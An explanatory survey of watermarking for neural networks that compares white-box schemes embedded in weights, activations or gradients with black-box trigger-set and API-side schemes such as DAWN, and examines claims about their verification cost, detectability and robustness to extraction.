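# Black-box and white-box watermarking of neural networks: access, verification cost, statistical detection and robustness

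## What a model watermark is for, and the claim to be tested

A model watermark is a secret mark that the owner of a neural network puts into it to recognise copies later. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed the first one in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, taking the idea from the hidden marks that identify the copyright owner of an image or a recording. The mark does not prevent theft, but an owner who finds a suspicious model can check it for the mark and, if the mark is there, claim the model, as Boenisch (2020) explains in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*.

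Owners want this because a network is expensive to train and easy to copy. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $40 million, while a finished model is a file that anyone with access can duplicate. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner with early access. Later that year a team released a model called Llama3-V without crediting the open model it was built on, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it after public criticism. In September 2026 the US government, on behalf of American AI firms, accused Chinese firms of copying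 AI technology, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

A watermarking scheme involves three parties. The owner trains the model, embeds the mark and keeps the watermark key, the secret needed to read it. The thief has a copy of the model through a break-in, a leak or a breach of licence. The verifier checks the suspect model for the mark. The owner can also be the verifier, but convincing a court requires a verifier whom others believe, and Yao and colleagues assume a fully trusted third party. Boenisch adds that some marks would serve the owner privately but fail in court, because nothing links them to the owner's identity.

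### What the parties can reach

Most of the early schemes protect classifiers. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". It has layers of simple units and a very large set of numbers, the weights (or parameters), which determine how strongly each unit acts on the next. Every layer computes intermediate values from the input, called activations, and passes them on. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each input.

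Training sets a network's weights. The network answers many examples, a loss function measures how far the answers are from the correct ones, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce that loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained network, often with less data and for a somewhat different task, and takes far less computation than training from scratch.

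A neural network has room for a watermark because it usually has many more weights than its task requires, so many different settings of the weights give almost equally good answers. Uchida and colleagues steer the training towards one of these settings that also carries the owner's mark.

How much of a model a thief can see depends on how the owner releases it. Abduljabbar and Younis (2026) distinguish two modes of release in their review of the field, *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models*. The owner may distribute the whole model, for example inside a mobile app that needs to respond quickly. Every user then has *weight access*, and a thief among them can copy, fine-tune or compress the model. Alternatively, the owner may keep the model on a server and offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send inputs and receive outputs.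 Customers then have *query access* and cannot see the weights.

Query access is enough for a form of theft called model extraction. The thief collects suitable unlabelled inputs, labels them by querying the model, and trains a new network on the input-label pairs. This network, called a surrogate model, learns its behaviour from the original but has its own weights.

### White-box and black-box, zero-bit and multi-bit

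Verifying a white-box watermark requires the suspect model's parameters or internal activations. For example, Uchida and colleagues embed a string of bits in the weights of one layer, and the verifier reads the string with a secret matrix. Verifying a black-box watermark requires only sending inputs to the suspect model and reading its outputs. The owner usually trains the model on a *trigger set*, a secret collection of inputs with outputs the owner chose, such as abstract pictures with arbitrary labels. An unrelated model is unlikely to give most of those labels, so a suspect model that gives nearly all of them is probably a copy.

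A mark that relies on special inputs can be either black-box or white-box. *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) separates static marks, which the verifier reads directly from the weights, from dynamic marks, which appear only in the network's reaction to particular inputs. A dynamic mark is black-box if the reaction shows in the final output, where queries can detect it, and white-box if the verifier has to inspect the activations of a middle layer. A verifier who holds the weights can also check black-box marks by running the model, but queries alone cannot detect a mark that leaves the outputs unchanged.

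Researchers also apply "white-box" and "black-box" to attackers, which causes confusion. A "black-box attack" normally means that the thief had only query access, whatever kind of watermark the model carried, so a paper can describe a white-box attack on a black-box watermark. It is clearer to use the two terms only for the watermark and to describe the thief as having weight access or query access. The type of watermark and the thief's access are independent, and both affect the outcome. Boenisch notes that a thief who copies the weights probably copies the watermark too, while one who extracts the model through an API may leave some or all of it behind.

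Watermarks also differ in how much information they carry. A zero-bit watermark shows only whether it is present, while a multi-bit watermark carries a message, which might be the owner's digital signature or a serial number. With *N* bits there are 2^*N* possible messages, and the zero-bit watermark is so named because only one mark exists (2^0 = 1). Uchida and colleagues suggest giving each recipient of a model a copy with its own mark, so that the owner can tell whose copy leaked. That information would be useful in a case like Mistral's, where partners had early access. Black-box watermarks are more often zero-bit, which Li and colleagues attribute to the fact that a few labels can carry less information than thousands of weights. Abduljabbar and Younis still found few multi-bit schemes among black-box watermarks in work up to 2025.

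Watermarks in generated text and images are a different subject, because they mark a model's output so that people can trace it, while a model watermark marks the model itself. Recent papers also use the word "fingerprint". It used to mean recognising a model by traits it already had, but Xu and colleagues also use it for marks added to a model, and count the trigger set as an "invasive" fingerprint.

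### The requirements

Researchers judge watermarking schemes by a fairly stable list of requirements, though they do not always agree on the names. Two of the usual measures are bit error rate and watermark retention. Bit error rate is the share of message bits that the verifier reads wrongly, which is one half for random guessing. Watermark retention is the share of trigger inputs for which a copy of the model still gives the owner's chosen output.

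| Requirement | What a scheme has to achieve | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The marked model does its original task about as well as an unmarked one | Accuracy on test data, with and without the mark |
| Robustness | The mark survives changes to the model, including deliberate attempts to remove it | Bit error rate or watermark retention after the change |
| Integrity | The verifier does not find the mark in models that never carried it | Rate of false matches |
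| Undetectability | Nobody without the key can tell that the model carries a mark | Success of a detector, compared with guessing |
| Capacity | The mark can carry a long message | Number of bits |
| Efficiency | Embedding and verification take little time and computation | Extra training time, cost of a check |

The first list of watermark requirements, which Uchida and colleagues drew up in 2017, did not include integrity. Boenisch's list does, to protect honest parties whose models happen to resemble the owner's. She separates integrity from reliability, which means not missing real copies. A scheme needs both, she argues, because a verifier who declared every model stolen would never miss a theft but would be useless. Li and colleagues use "integrity" to cover both missed copies and false accusations.

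Of these terms, "security" varies most in meaning. Uchida and colleagues use it to mean that unauthorised people cannot access, read or modify the mark. Li and colleagues use it to mean resistance to an attacker who knows at least part of the method and tries to destroy the mark. In the review by Abduljabbar and Younis, it means undetectability. A scheme that one paper calls secure may therefore not be secure in another paper's sense.

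The requirements also conflict. Li and colleagues place fidelity, robustness and capacity at the corners of a triangle, because improving one tends to worsen another. The simplest way to make a message robust is to spread each bit over many weights, which leaves fewer weights for other bits. Error-correcting codes also reduce capacity, because their redundant bits take the place of message bits. The triangle leaves out undetectability, which the best-known comparison of white-box and black-box marks depends on.

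### The claim of 2019

That comparison comes from Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. The paper is about removing black-box marks and compares the two kinds only in passing, in its introduction. They write that "Black-box watermarking can be verified more easily than white-box watermarking", because the verifier needs only API access to the service that uses the stolen model, whereas a white-box check requires all of the model's parameters. They add that black-box marks are "more likely to be resilient against statistical attacks".

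The first half of the claim follows almost directly from the definitions. A thief who sells access to a stolen model has no reason to hand over its weights, and Boenisch considers weight access an unrealistic assumption in many cases. "All" the parameters is an overstatement for some schemes, since the mark of Uchida and colleagues sits in a single layer, but a thief would presumably guard that layer as closely as the rest. "Easily" accounts only for access, and not for how many queries the check takes, whether the service answers them honestly, or how much a match proves. Researchers still repeat this half of the claim. *ComMark* (2025), which presents a newer black-box scheme, calls the black-box approach "more practical and widely adopted" for the same reason.

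In a statistical attack, a thief without the key looks for traces of the watermark in the distribution of the model's weights or activations. Embedding a watermark can push the weights away from the spread of values that ordinary training produces, and a thief who notices this learns that there is something to remove. The thief can then repeat the test during removal to judge when to stop.

Shafieinejad and colleagues cite one source for the claim that black-box marks resist such attacks better, *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019). Florian Kerschbaum is an author of both papers. Wang and Kerschbaum attacked one white-box scheme, that of Uchida and colleagues, and found that it alters the distribution of the weights enough to reveal the mark. This is good evidence against that scheme. Inferring a general advantage for black-box marks requires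 assuming that other white-box schemes leave similar traces and that training a model on a trigger set leaves weaker ones. An attack on a single white-box scheme can't establish either assumption.

Later in their paper, Shafieinejad and colleagues extend the charge to white-box methods in general, calling them susceptible to statistical attacks. They cite four papers but present no further attack to support the claim. The first paper is by Uchida and colleagues, and the second is a follow-up by the same group. The third presents DeepMarks, which writes its code into the distribution of the weights. The fourth, by Wang and Kerschbaum themselves, is titled *Robust and undetectable white-box watermarks for deep neural networks*, so at least one of the listed schemes was an attempt to fix this weakness.

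Besides the removal attacks, they built a property inference attack, a classifier trained on many marked and unmarked models to tell the two apart. It detected a black-box mark more often than chance, and they present this as proof that trigger-set marks can be detected.

None of this strictly contradicts the claim, because the claim is about likelihood and can't be refuted by one white-box scheme that escapes detection or one black-box scheme that is detected. Testing it would require comparing several schemes of each kind using detectors of similar strength, which Shafieinejad and colleagues did not do. The claim also concerns only detection, whereas their query-access attack removes black-box marks by training a new model on the old one's answers, which a thief can do without finding out whether there was a mark.

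## How a white-box watermark is written into the parameters

Uchida and colleagues embed their watermark during training by adding a term to the loss function. They work with image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which hold sets of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image and responds to local patterns such as edges. In their main experiments, the watermarked layer has 64 filters of 576 weights each (3 × 3 positions for each of 64 input channels), or 36,864 weights in total.

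### From filters to bits

The owner first picks a layer and averages its filters position by position, which turns 64 filters of 576 weights into one list of 576 numbers, called *w*. A thief can shuffle the filters without changing the network's answers by shuffling the next layer's inputs to match. This would destroy a mark that depended on filter order, but it leaves the average unchanged. Averaging doesn't protect against shuffling the previous layer's filters, which reorders the marked layer's input channels and therefore rearranges *w*.

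Next the owner draws a secret matrix *X*, the watermark key, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each of the *M* numbers in *w*. To read bit *j*, the verifier multiplies each number in *w* by the matching entry in row *j* and adds up the products:

pⱼ = Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … + Xⱼₘwₘ

The result pⱼ is a projection of the weights onto that row of the key. The bit is 1 if pⱼ is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Reading an unmarked network this way also gives a string of bits, but the string is random and will match about half the bits of any message.

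The owner needs the network to yield a particular message *b*, and so trains it on a combined loss:

E = E₀ + λR

R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−pⱼ))

E₀ is the ordinary loss for classifying images, R is a penalty for bits that come out wrong, and λ sets how much the penalty counts (Uchida and colleagues use 0.01). The formula for yⱼ, the sigmoid function, maps the projection to a value between 0 and 1, which is above one half when the bit reads as 1. R is close to zero when every yⱼ is close to the bit the owner wants. It is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, except that the multipliers in *X* stay fixed and training adjusts *w*, which takes the place of the data.

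### An example with four weights and two bits

Suppose a layer has only two filters, (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Their average is *w* = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.1), regardless of their order. The owner wants to embed the message 1, 0 and has a key, which we assume contains only whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Bit | Row of the key | Wanted | Projection before the step | Projection after the step |
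|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.40, reads 1 | 0.76, reads 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.30, reads 1 | −0.24, reads 0 |

Before the step, bit 2 is wrong. The sigmoid turns the two projections into y₁ = 0.599 and y₂ = 0.574, so the errors yⱼ − bⱼ are −0.401 and 0.574. The gradient of R, which gives the direction in which the penalty grows fastest, is the sum of the key's rows, each multiplied by its error. Here it is about (0.173, 0.976, 0.574, −0.976). Training moves the weights the opposite way, so subtracting 0.2 times the gradient gives *w* = (0.165, −0.295, 0.185, 0.295). The second projection is now negative, both bits are right, and the penalty has fallen from 1.37 to 0.97.

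The steps in real training are much smaller. Uchida and colleagues multiply the penalty's gradient by λ and by a learning rate that starts at 0.1, which together scale it to a thousandth at first. The ordinary loss also changes the same weights at each step. They train for 200 passes through the images, so the bits can flip gradually.

### Why the key is random

The choice of key affects how much the weights have to change. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network using three designs of key. The network's test error was 8.04% without a watermark, 8.21% when each bit depended on a single averaged weight, 8.37% when each bit depended on the difference between two weights, and 7.97% with a key of random numbers from a normal distribution. With the random key, the watermarking penalty remaining after training was more than a hundred times smaller than with either alternative.

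When a projection depends on one weight, raising the projection by 1 means moving that weight by 1, which is a large change. In a random row, the squares of the 576 entries add up to about 576, so the smallest change that raises the projection by 1 moves each weight by roughly 1/576. A 256-bit message needs 256 such changes, but they have random signs and partly cancel. Uchida and colleagues also used a message of all ones. With the single-weight key, this forced 256 averaged weights to be positive, and many weights in the layer piled up near 2. With a random key, the choice of message hardly matters, because reversing the sign of a row gives another equally likely key.

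"Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks" also reports an attempt to write the bits into a finished network without training it on images. The method searched for weights that minimized the distance from the original weights plus λ times a penalty for wrong bits. With λ = 1, about 32% of the bits were still wrong. With λ = 10, every bit was right, but the test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. Without joint training, the ordinary loss does not counteract harmful changes to the weights, and the rest of the network cannot adjust to them.

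The owner can also embed the mark in a network that is already trained. Continuing to train such a network on its original images gave an error of 7.70% with the mark and 7.66% without. Uchida and colleagues also embedded a mark without labels, by using the network's own predictions as training targets. A platform that hosts models could do this for an owner who doesn't share the labels.

### The general form

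Wang and Kerschbaum (2021), who designed *RIGA* to be harder to detect, describe white-box marks with three functions. The first selects features from the model, the second (the extractor) turns those features into a message, and the third measures the distance between that message and the owner's. The owner embeds the mark by training on the ordinary loss plus λ times the distance, and the verifier checks for it by applying the first two functions to the suspect model. One part of the key is used to locate the features and another to decode them. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the features are one layer's weights, the extractor is the projection followed by the sigmoid, and the distance is R.

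Training can only reduce a distance that changes smoothly with the weights, so the loss uses a sigmoid. The verifier can instead use a hard cut-off at zero. Within these limits, the owner can choose almost any feature that the weights influence.

### Activations instead of weights

*DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) puts the mark into the activations of a hidden layer, which lies between the input and the output. Pictures of the same class tend to produce similar activations, so the activations form one cluster per class. DeepSigns treats each cluster as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud around a centre, and puts the mark in the centres.

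The owner picks one or more classes at random, sets aside a secret set of training images from those classes (1% of the training data in the experiments), and draws a random projection matrix. The centre of each chosen class, a list of numbers, takes the place of *w*. The owner multiplies it by the matrix, applies the sigmoid, and reads values above one half as 1.

The owner embeds the mark by fine-tuning the network with two penalties. The first pulls the activations of each chosen class towards their centre and pushes that centre away from those of other classes. A tight cluster lets a verifier estimate the centre accurately from a limited number of images. Li, Wang and Barni note in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* that the separation also helps the network tell the classes apart. The second penalty is the same as R, with the projected centres in place of the projected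 weights. *DICTION* (2022), a later scheme that also marks activations, fits DeepSigns into the general form by treating the secret images as part of the key.

To read the mark, the verifier runs the secret images through the suspect model, averages the activations for each chosen class, and projects the averages with the matrix. The mark is white-box in practice because an ordinary API does not return activations, although Darvish Rouhani and colleagues describe the owner getting them by querying a remote service. DeepSigns also includes a separate mark for the output layer, which uses a trigger set.

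### Correlation with an owner's code

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) marks the weights differently in each customer's copy and aims to identify customers who combine their copies to blur the marks. The owner assigns each customer a binary code, replaces each 0 with −1, and multiplies each of a set of secret orthogonal vectors by the corresponding number. The sum of the multiplied vectors is that customer's fingerprint, *f*. The owner then fine-tunes a copy of the model with a penalty equal to the mean squared difference between *f* and the projection *Xw*. Uchida's penalty pushes the projection only toward the right signs, whereas this one pushes it toward specific values.

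To verify the watermark, the owner computes *Xw* from the suspect model and correlates it with each secret vector. In an example from Chen and colleagues with seven customers, customer 1 has the code 0010111, and an intact copy gives correlation scores of −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1. Reading each −1 as 0 recovers the code.

If customers 6 and 7 average their weights, the scores become 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0. A score stays at 1 only where both codes have a 1. With a cut-off of 0.85, the owner reads 1100000. The codes are designed so that every small group of customers shares a different pattern of ones, and only customers 6 and 7 share 1100000.

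### Gradients of the input

GradSigns, the scheme in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021), marks the input gradient, which can be measured without access to the model's parameters. This gradient measures how much the classifier's loss changes when each input pixel changes slightly. The owner chooses a secret set of pixels, a target class, and a key matrix with entries between −1 and 1. The feature is the average gradient at those pixels over images of the target class. As Uchida and colleagues do, the owner reads each bit from the sign of a projection of the feature and adds the same kind of penalty to the loss.

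A verifier with weight access can calculate the gradient exactly. A verifier with query access can estimate it by sending an image, changing one of the secret pixels by 0.0001, sending it again, and dividing the change in the loss by 0.0001. For each image, this takes one query per secret pixel plus one for the unchanged image. It also requires an API that returns probabilities, because a bare label would almost never change. Since queries are enough to verify it, GradSigns is a black-box watermark, although the owner embeds it like a white-box one, so Aramoon and colleagues compare it with other black-box schemes.

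### What the mark costs in accuracy

The four schemes all have published results on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes.

| Scheme | Network | Bits | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Wide residual network | 256 | 91.96% | 92.03% |
| DeepSigns | Wide residual network | 128 | 91.42% | 92.02% |
| DeepMarks | Wide residual network | 31 | 91.99% | 92.03% |
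| GradSigns | ResNet20 | 64 | 91.2% | 90.5% |

The watermark reduces the network's performance only slightly because the network has more weights than it needs. Each bit only requires *w* to lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the network can perform well with *w* on either side. The mark also needs only small changes to individual weights, as calculated earlier for the random key.

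Three of the marked networks are slightly more accurate than the unmarked ones. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues think this is because the penalties add a little noise, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. Extra training is at least as likely a cause. The DeepMarks network had an accuracy of 91.85% before any fine-tuning, 91.99% after fine-tuning without a mark, and 92.03% after fine-tuning with one. Most of the gain came without the mark, so the table uses the 91.99% figure. Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, tested Uchida's scheme and DeepSigns with four bits on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 78.47% to 80.06% with one and to 80.70% with the other, and it would be odd for two different penalties to both improve the network by about two points. Their paper also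 lists the table's 92.02% for DeepSigns as a four-bit result, while the original DeepSigns paper lists it as a 128-bit result, so the length of that mark is uncertain.

GradSigns is the only one of the four that loses accuracy here. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, which Aramoon and colleagues took from the paper that introduced ResNet20 instead of training an unmarked network themselves. They did train their own baselines for two other datasets, where a 64-bit mark lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.3% on photographs of house numbers and from 99.6% to 98.6% on faces. Some loss is to be expected, because two networks that give the same answer to every input also have the same input gradients. A mark in the gradients, unlike a mark in the weights, therefore has to change the answers a little.

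Embedding also takes little time. In DeepMarks, it added 2.6% to the training time of the CIFAR-10 network and 5.2% to that of a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits.

### How many bits fit

When the verifier reads the mark by projecting *w* onto the rows of a key, any message can be embedded if it has no more bits than *w* has numbers and the rows are linearly independent, as random rows practically always are. Some *w* then gives every projection the right sign. If the message has more bits than *w* has numbers, some messages of that length can't be embedded.

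Uchida and colleagues saw this when they embedded up to 2,048 bits in three layers. Embedding 2,048 bits in the layer where *w* had 2,304 numbers gave a test error of 7.75%, no worse than without a mark, but embedding them in the layer with 1,152 numbers raised the error to 8.93%. Averaging the filters therefore greatly reduces capacity, leaving 576 places for bits in their main layer of 36,864 weights. To get around the limit, they suggested replacing the projection with a small neural network, which RIGA later did.

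Darvish Rouhani and colleagues argue that activations offer more room for a watermark than weights, because weights are fixed and activations change with the input, but their results don't show this. DeepSigns stored up to 64 bits in a network for handwritten digits and up to 128 in two CIFAR-10 networks, and longer messages lowered accuracy and caused more bit errors. Aramoon and colleagues tested GradSigns with up to 64 bits. Using more secret pixels makes GradSigns embedding more reliable, but a verifier who has only an API must make another query per image for each added pixel.

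DeepMarks uses a 31-bit code that supports only 31 customers, although 31 freely chosen bits could distinguish more than two billion. This deliberate limit lets the owner identify any group of up to five customers who average their copies.

### Schemes of 2025 and 2026

Some recent work returns to marking a finished model without retraining it, which Uchida and colleagues could not do without drawbacks. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) adds a sequence from a chaotic formula to the weights of one layer, and the verifier searches for the formula's parameters that generated the sequence. This watermark does not yet carry a multi-bit message. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) obtains each user's mark by solving a linear system based on invariants, quantities that stay the same under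 certain changes to the weights.

*SEAL* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also embeds the watermark during training, but without adding a penalty to the loss. It marks LoRA weights, which people use to adapt a large model to a task. LoRA leaves the large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product *BA* is added to it. SEAL places a fixed secret matrix *C* between them, so the model trains with *W* + *BCA*, and *B* and *A* adapt to *C* through the ordinary loss. Training alternates between *C* and a second secret matrix, which the owner keeps private as further evidence. Before publishing, the owner splits *C* into two factors and merges one into *B* and the other into *A*, which leaves two matrices of the usual LoRA shape. Someone who has the original *B* and *A* can undo the merging and recover *C*.

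Oh and colleagues compared SEAL with plain LoRA on a set of commonsense reasoning tests. The language model LLaMA-2-7B scored an average of 82.73 with SEAL and 81.67 with plain LoRA. The plain LoRA scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.03, so the results suggest that SEAL does not reduce performance, but not that it improves it.

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) adapts the projection for open language models that pass from one developer to the next. Each developer fine-tunes the model and adds a mark, and the earlier marks should survive. The method still reads each bit from the sign of a projection, but it chooses the weights that carry the bit differently. Before embedding, the developer looks for directions in each layer's activations that matter to the model's output and change little under compression. Large weights connected to those directions become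 the candidates, and the developer's private key selects a group of them for each bit. Yao and colleagues also use the key to select the weights, through a hash of it that doubles as the message.

The other change in LineageMark is that every projection must stay some distance from zero. Uchida's rule only requires a projection to be on the right side of zero, and one close to zero can flip after a small change to the weights. In the example with four weights, bit 2 ended at −0.24 and would flip more easily than bit 1 at 0.76. The margin makes bits less likely to flip when later developers fine-tune the model and add their own marks. Each developer can check for their mark with only their own key and the current model's weights.

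## How a black-box watermark is trained into the model's answers

An owner who can only send queries to a suspect model needs a mark that shows in its answers. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) made this mark from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a network so that it gives wrong outputs for particular inputs and works normally on all others. Backdoors are a known security problem because attackers plant them in other people's models. In this method, the owner plants one in their own model and later uses it as evidence of where a copy came from.

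### The trigger-set procedure

The owner starts by collecting the trigger set. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract pictures that belong to none of the network's classes and assigned each one a random class. One of them was labeled "automobile".

The owner then trains the network on the ordinary data and the trigger set together. For CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues used 100 ordinary pictures and two from the trigger set in each training step. A pass through the 50,000 training pictures takes 500 steps and includes 1,000 trigger pictures, so each trigger appears about ten times as often as any ordinary picture. They also tried four or eight triggers per step, but two worked best.

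After training, the marked network gave the chosen label for all 100 triggers. An unmarked network did so for 7 triggers on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Guessing would produce roughly the same results. The owner can also continue training a finished network with the trigger set. This reached 100% too, but marks trained in from the start survive later changes to the network better.

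Finally, the owner keeps the pictures and their labels secret, because anyone who has them can retrain the network to answer differently. Since the pictures and labels are chosen at random, someone who sees some of the pairs learns nothing about the others. The owner can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the set, which fixes its contents without revealing them.

### Why a network can learn arbitrary labels

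No rule connects an abstract picture to its random label, so the network has to memorise each pair. The spare weights that leave room for a white-box mark also make this possible. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training classifiers of several sizes on ordinary pictures plus 250 with wrong labels. With plain training, most of the networks learned the wrong labels at least as well as the task. Some small networks failed to learn them under certain settings, but those networks also reached only about 10% accuracy on handwritten digits, no better than guessing. Techniques that discourage a network from fitting individual examples weakened the memorisation in only a few cases.

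Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are two numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The owner also wants the answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in the ordinary task. The network computes a score and answers 1 if the score is positive:

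s = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

R leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For ordinary inputs, the score simplifies to the ordinary rule, x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the network answers them all correctly. When x₂ = −1, the score becomes x₁ and the network gives the watermark answer, 1, whereas the ordinary rule would give a score of x₁ − 2 and the answer 0.

The example also shows that a copy of the network can lose the mark. Jia and colleagues trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs, which included no example of the owner's exception. The copy learned the score 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, with R still turning negative inputs into 0. At x₂ = −1 this score is never higher than −0.04, so the mark is gone.

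A similar separation appeared in a trained network with 32 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. Its triggers were digits with a small white square in one corner. The triggers activated different units from the ordinary digits, and fewer of them. The same was true of a larger network.

### Which inputs to use as triggers

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger: training pictures with added content such as a logo, training pictures with a fixed pattern of random noise, and pictures unrelated to the task. Shafieinejad and colleagues point out that all triggers with the logo or the noise get the same label, while abstract or unrelated pictures get various labels. The network can therefore learn a rule, for example that anything with this logo is an aeroplane, and the owner can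 make new triggers at any time by adding the logo to more pictures. Unrelated pictures give the network no rule to learn, so the owner can test a suspect model only with the pictures used in training.

A logo also visibly links the mark to its owner, which abstract pictures don't. But a thief who discovers the logo has the whole watermark key. The owner also has to choose the added pattern carefully. Jia and colleagues give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1, which makes it look like a 7. If 7 is the chosen label, a network without the watermark would also answer 7.

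To limit damage to the network, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, use inputs that already lie close to the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. Ordinary pictures with their correct labels cannot identify a model, because every good classifier gives the same answers. Arbitrary pictures with changed labels can, but they may lie far from the boundary, and moving it that far could spoil many other answers.

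They find these inputs with a standard method for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The method calculates, for each pixel of a picture *x*, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's loss *J*, and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the harmful direction:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Some of the altered pictures now get a wrong label, such as a 2 that the network labels as a 9, while others still get the right one. The owner takes equal numbers of both and fine-tunes the network until it classifies all of them correctly. The misclassified pictures carry the mark, and the others limit how far the border moves. The chosen outputs are therefore the correct labels, and the marked network gives them on pictures that other networks are likely to misclassify. However, adversarial examples often work in similar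 ways on different networks, so an independently trained network may also give many of the owner's answers.

*BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) uses the same kind of input to carry a multi-bit message, and adds a filter against such accidental matches. The owner first calculates the network's average output for each class and sorts the classes into two groups, putting classes with similar outputs together. One group stands for 0 and the other for 1. For each bit of the message, the owner takes a picture from a class in that bit's group and alters it so that the network assigns it to a class in the other group. The owner labels the altered picture with its original class, then fine-tunes the network to give these labels, with an extra penalty whenever an answer falls into the wrong group. To read the message, the verifier sends the pictures in order and notes the group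 of each answer.

For the filter, Chen and colleagues start with ten times as many altered pictures as the message has bits. They keep only those that the marked network labels correctly and that four unmarked networks (the original and three fine-tuned versions of it) all mislabel. The output-layer mark in DeepSigns uses a similar filter, according to a 2018 comparison by Chen and colleagues. Its triggers are random images with random labels, and the owner keeps those that the marked network labels correctly and the unmarked one mislabels.

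Splitting the classes into two groups gives one bit per query. Chen and colleagues suggest using more groups for longer messages, but with ten classes a single label can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

Jia and colleagues try to make the network process triggers and ordinary inputs with the same units rather than separate ones, so that a thief who copies the ordinary behaviour copies the mark too. The owner adds a small pattern to pictures of one class and labels them as another class, called the target class. Training then mixes the activations for these triggers with those for ordinary pictures of the target class.

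The measure of mixing is the soft nearest neighbour loss. For each picture *i*, it compares the distances *d* between that picture's activations and those of the others:

sᵢ = (sum of e^(−d²/T) over pictures in the same group) / (sum of e^(−d²/T) over all other pictures)

The two groups are the triggers and the ordinary target-class pictures, and *T* sets how quickly a picture's influence falls with distance. The loss is the average of −ln sᵢ. If the groups form separate clusters, each picture's neighbours belong to its own group, so sᵢ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two equally large groups overlap completely, sᵢ is about one half and the loss is about 0.69. The owner wants overlap, so the training subtracts this loss, summed over the layers and multiplied by a weight κ, from the ordinary loss. This subtraction happens only in occasional batches that contain both groups, and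 the batches in between train the ordinary task.

Across six pairs of data set and network, copies trained on the marked model's answers still gave the chosen label for 38% of the triggers on average, compared with 6% for an ordinary trigger set. Both figures exclude matches that an unmarked network would also give. The mark was sometimes weak even in the owner's network, which on CIFAR-10 reached only 26% by this measure, and 20% with the ordinary trigger set.

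### DAWN: marking the answers at the API

DAWN, by Szyller and colleagues, makes a thief who extracts a model train the watermark into the copy. It leaves the owner's model unchanged and instead falsifies a small share of the API's answers, typically less than 0.5%. A thief who trains a model on these answers also memorises the false ones. The falsified answers and their queries then serve as the trigger set.

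DAWN uses a keyed hash to decide which answers to falsify. The hash turns the input and a secret key into 256 bits that look random but are always the same for that input. The API reads the first 128 bits as a number and falsifies the answer if the number is below r × 2^128, where *r* is the share of answers to falsify. The other 128 bits determine how the API shuffles the highest class probabilities to put a wrong class on top.

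If *r* is 0.5% and a thief has the API label 50,000 pictures, about 250 labels will be false, and the owner can work out which ones. Each customer sends different pictures and therefore collects a different trigger set, so the owner can also tell whose queries trained the copy. The API gives everyone the same answer for the same input, so the thief can't detect false labels by repeating a query or comparing two accounts.

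The thief could still send slightly altered versions of a picture and discard the picture if the label changes. To prevent this, DAWN can calculate the hash from a simplified version of the activations in the middle of the owner's network, which hardly change when the picture is slightly altered.

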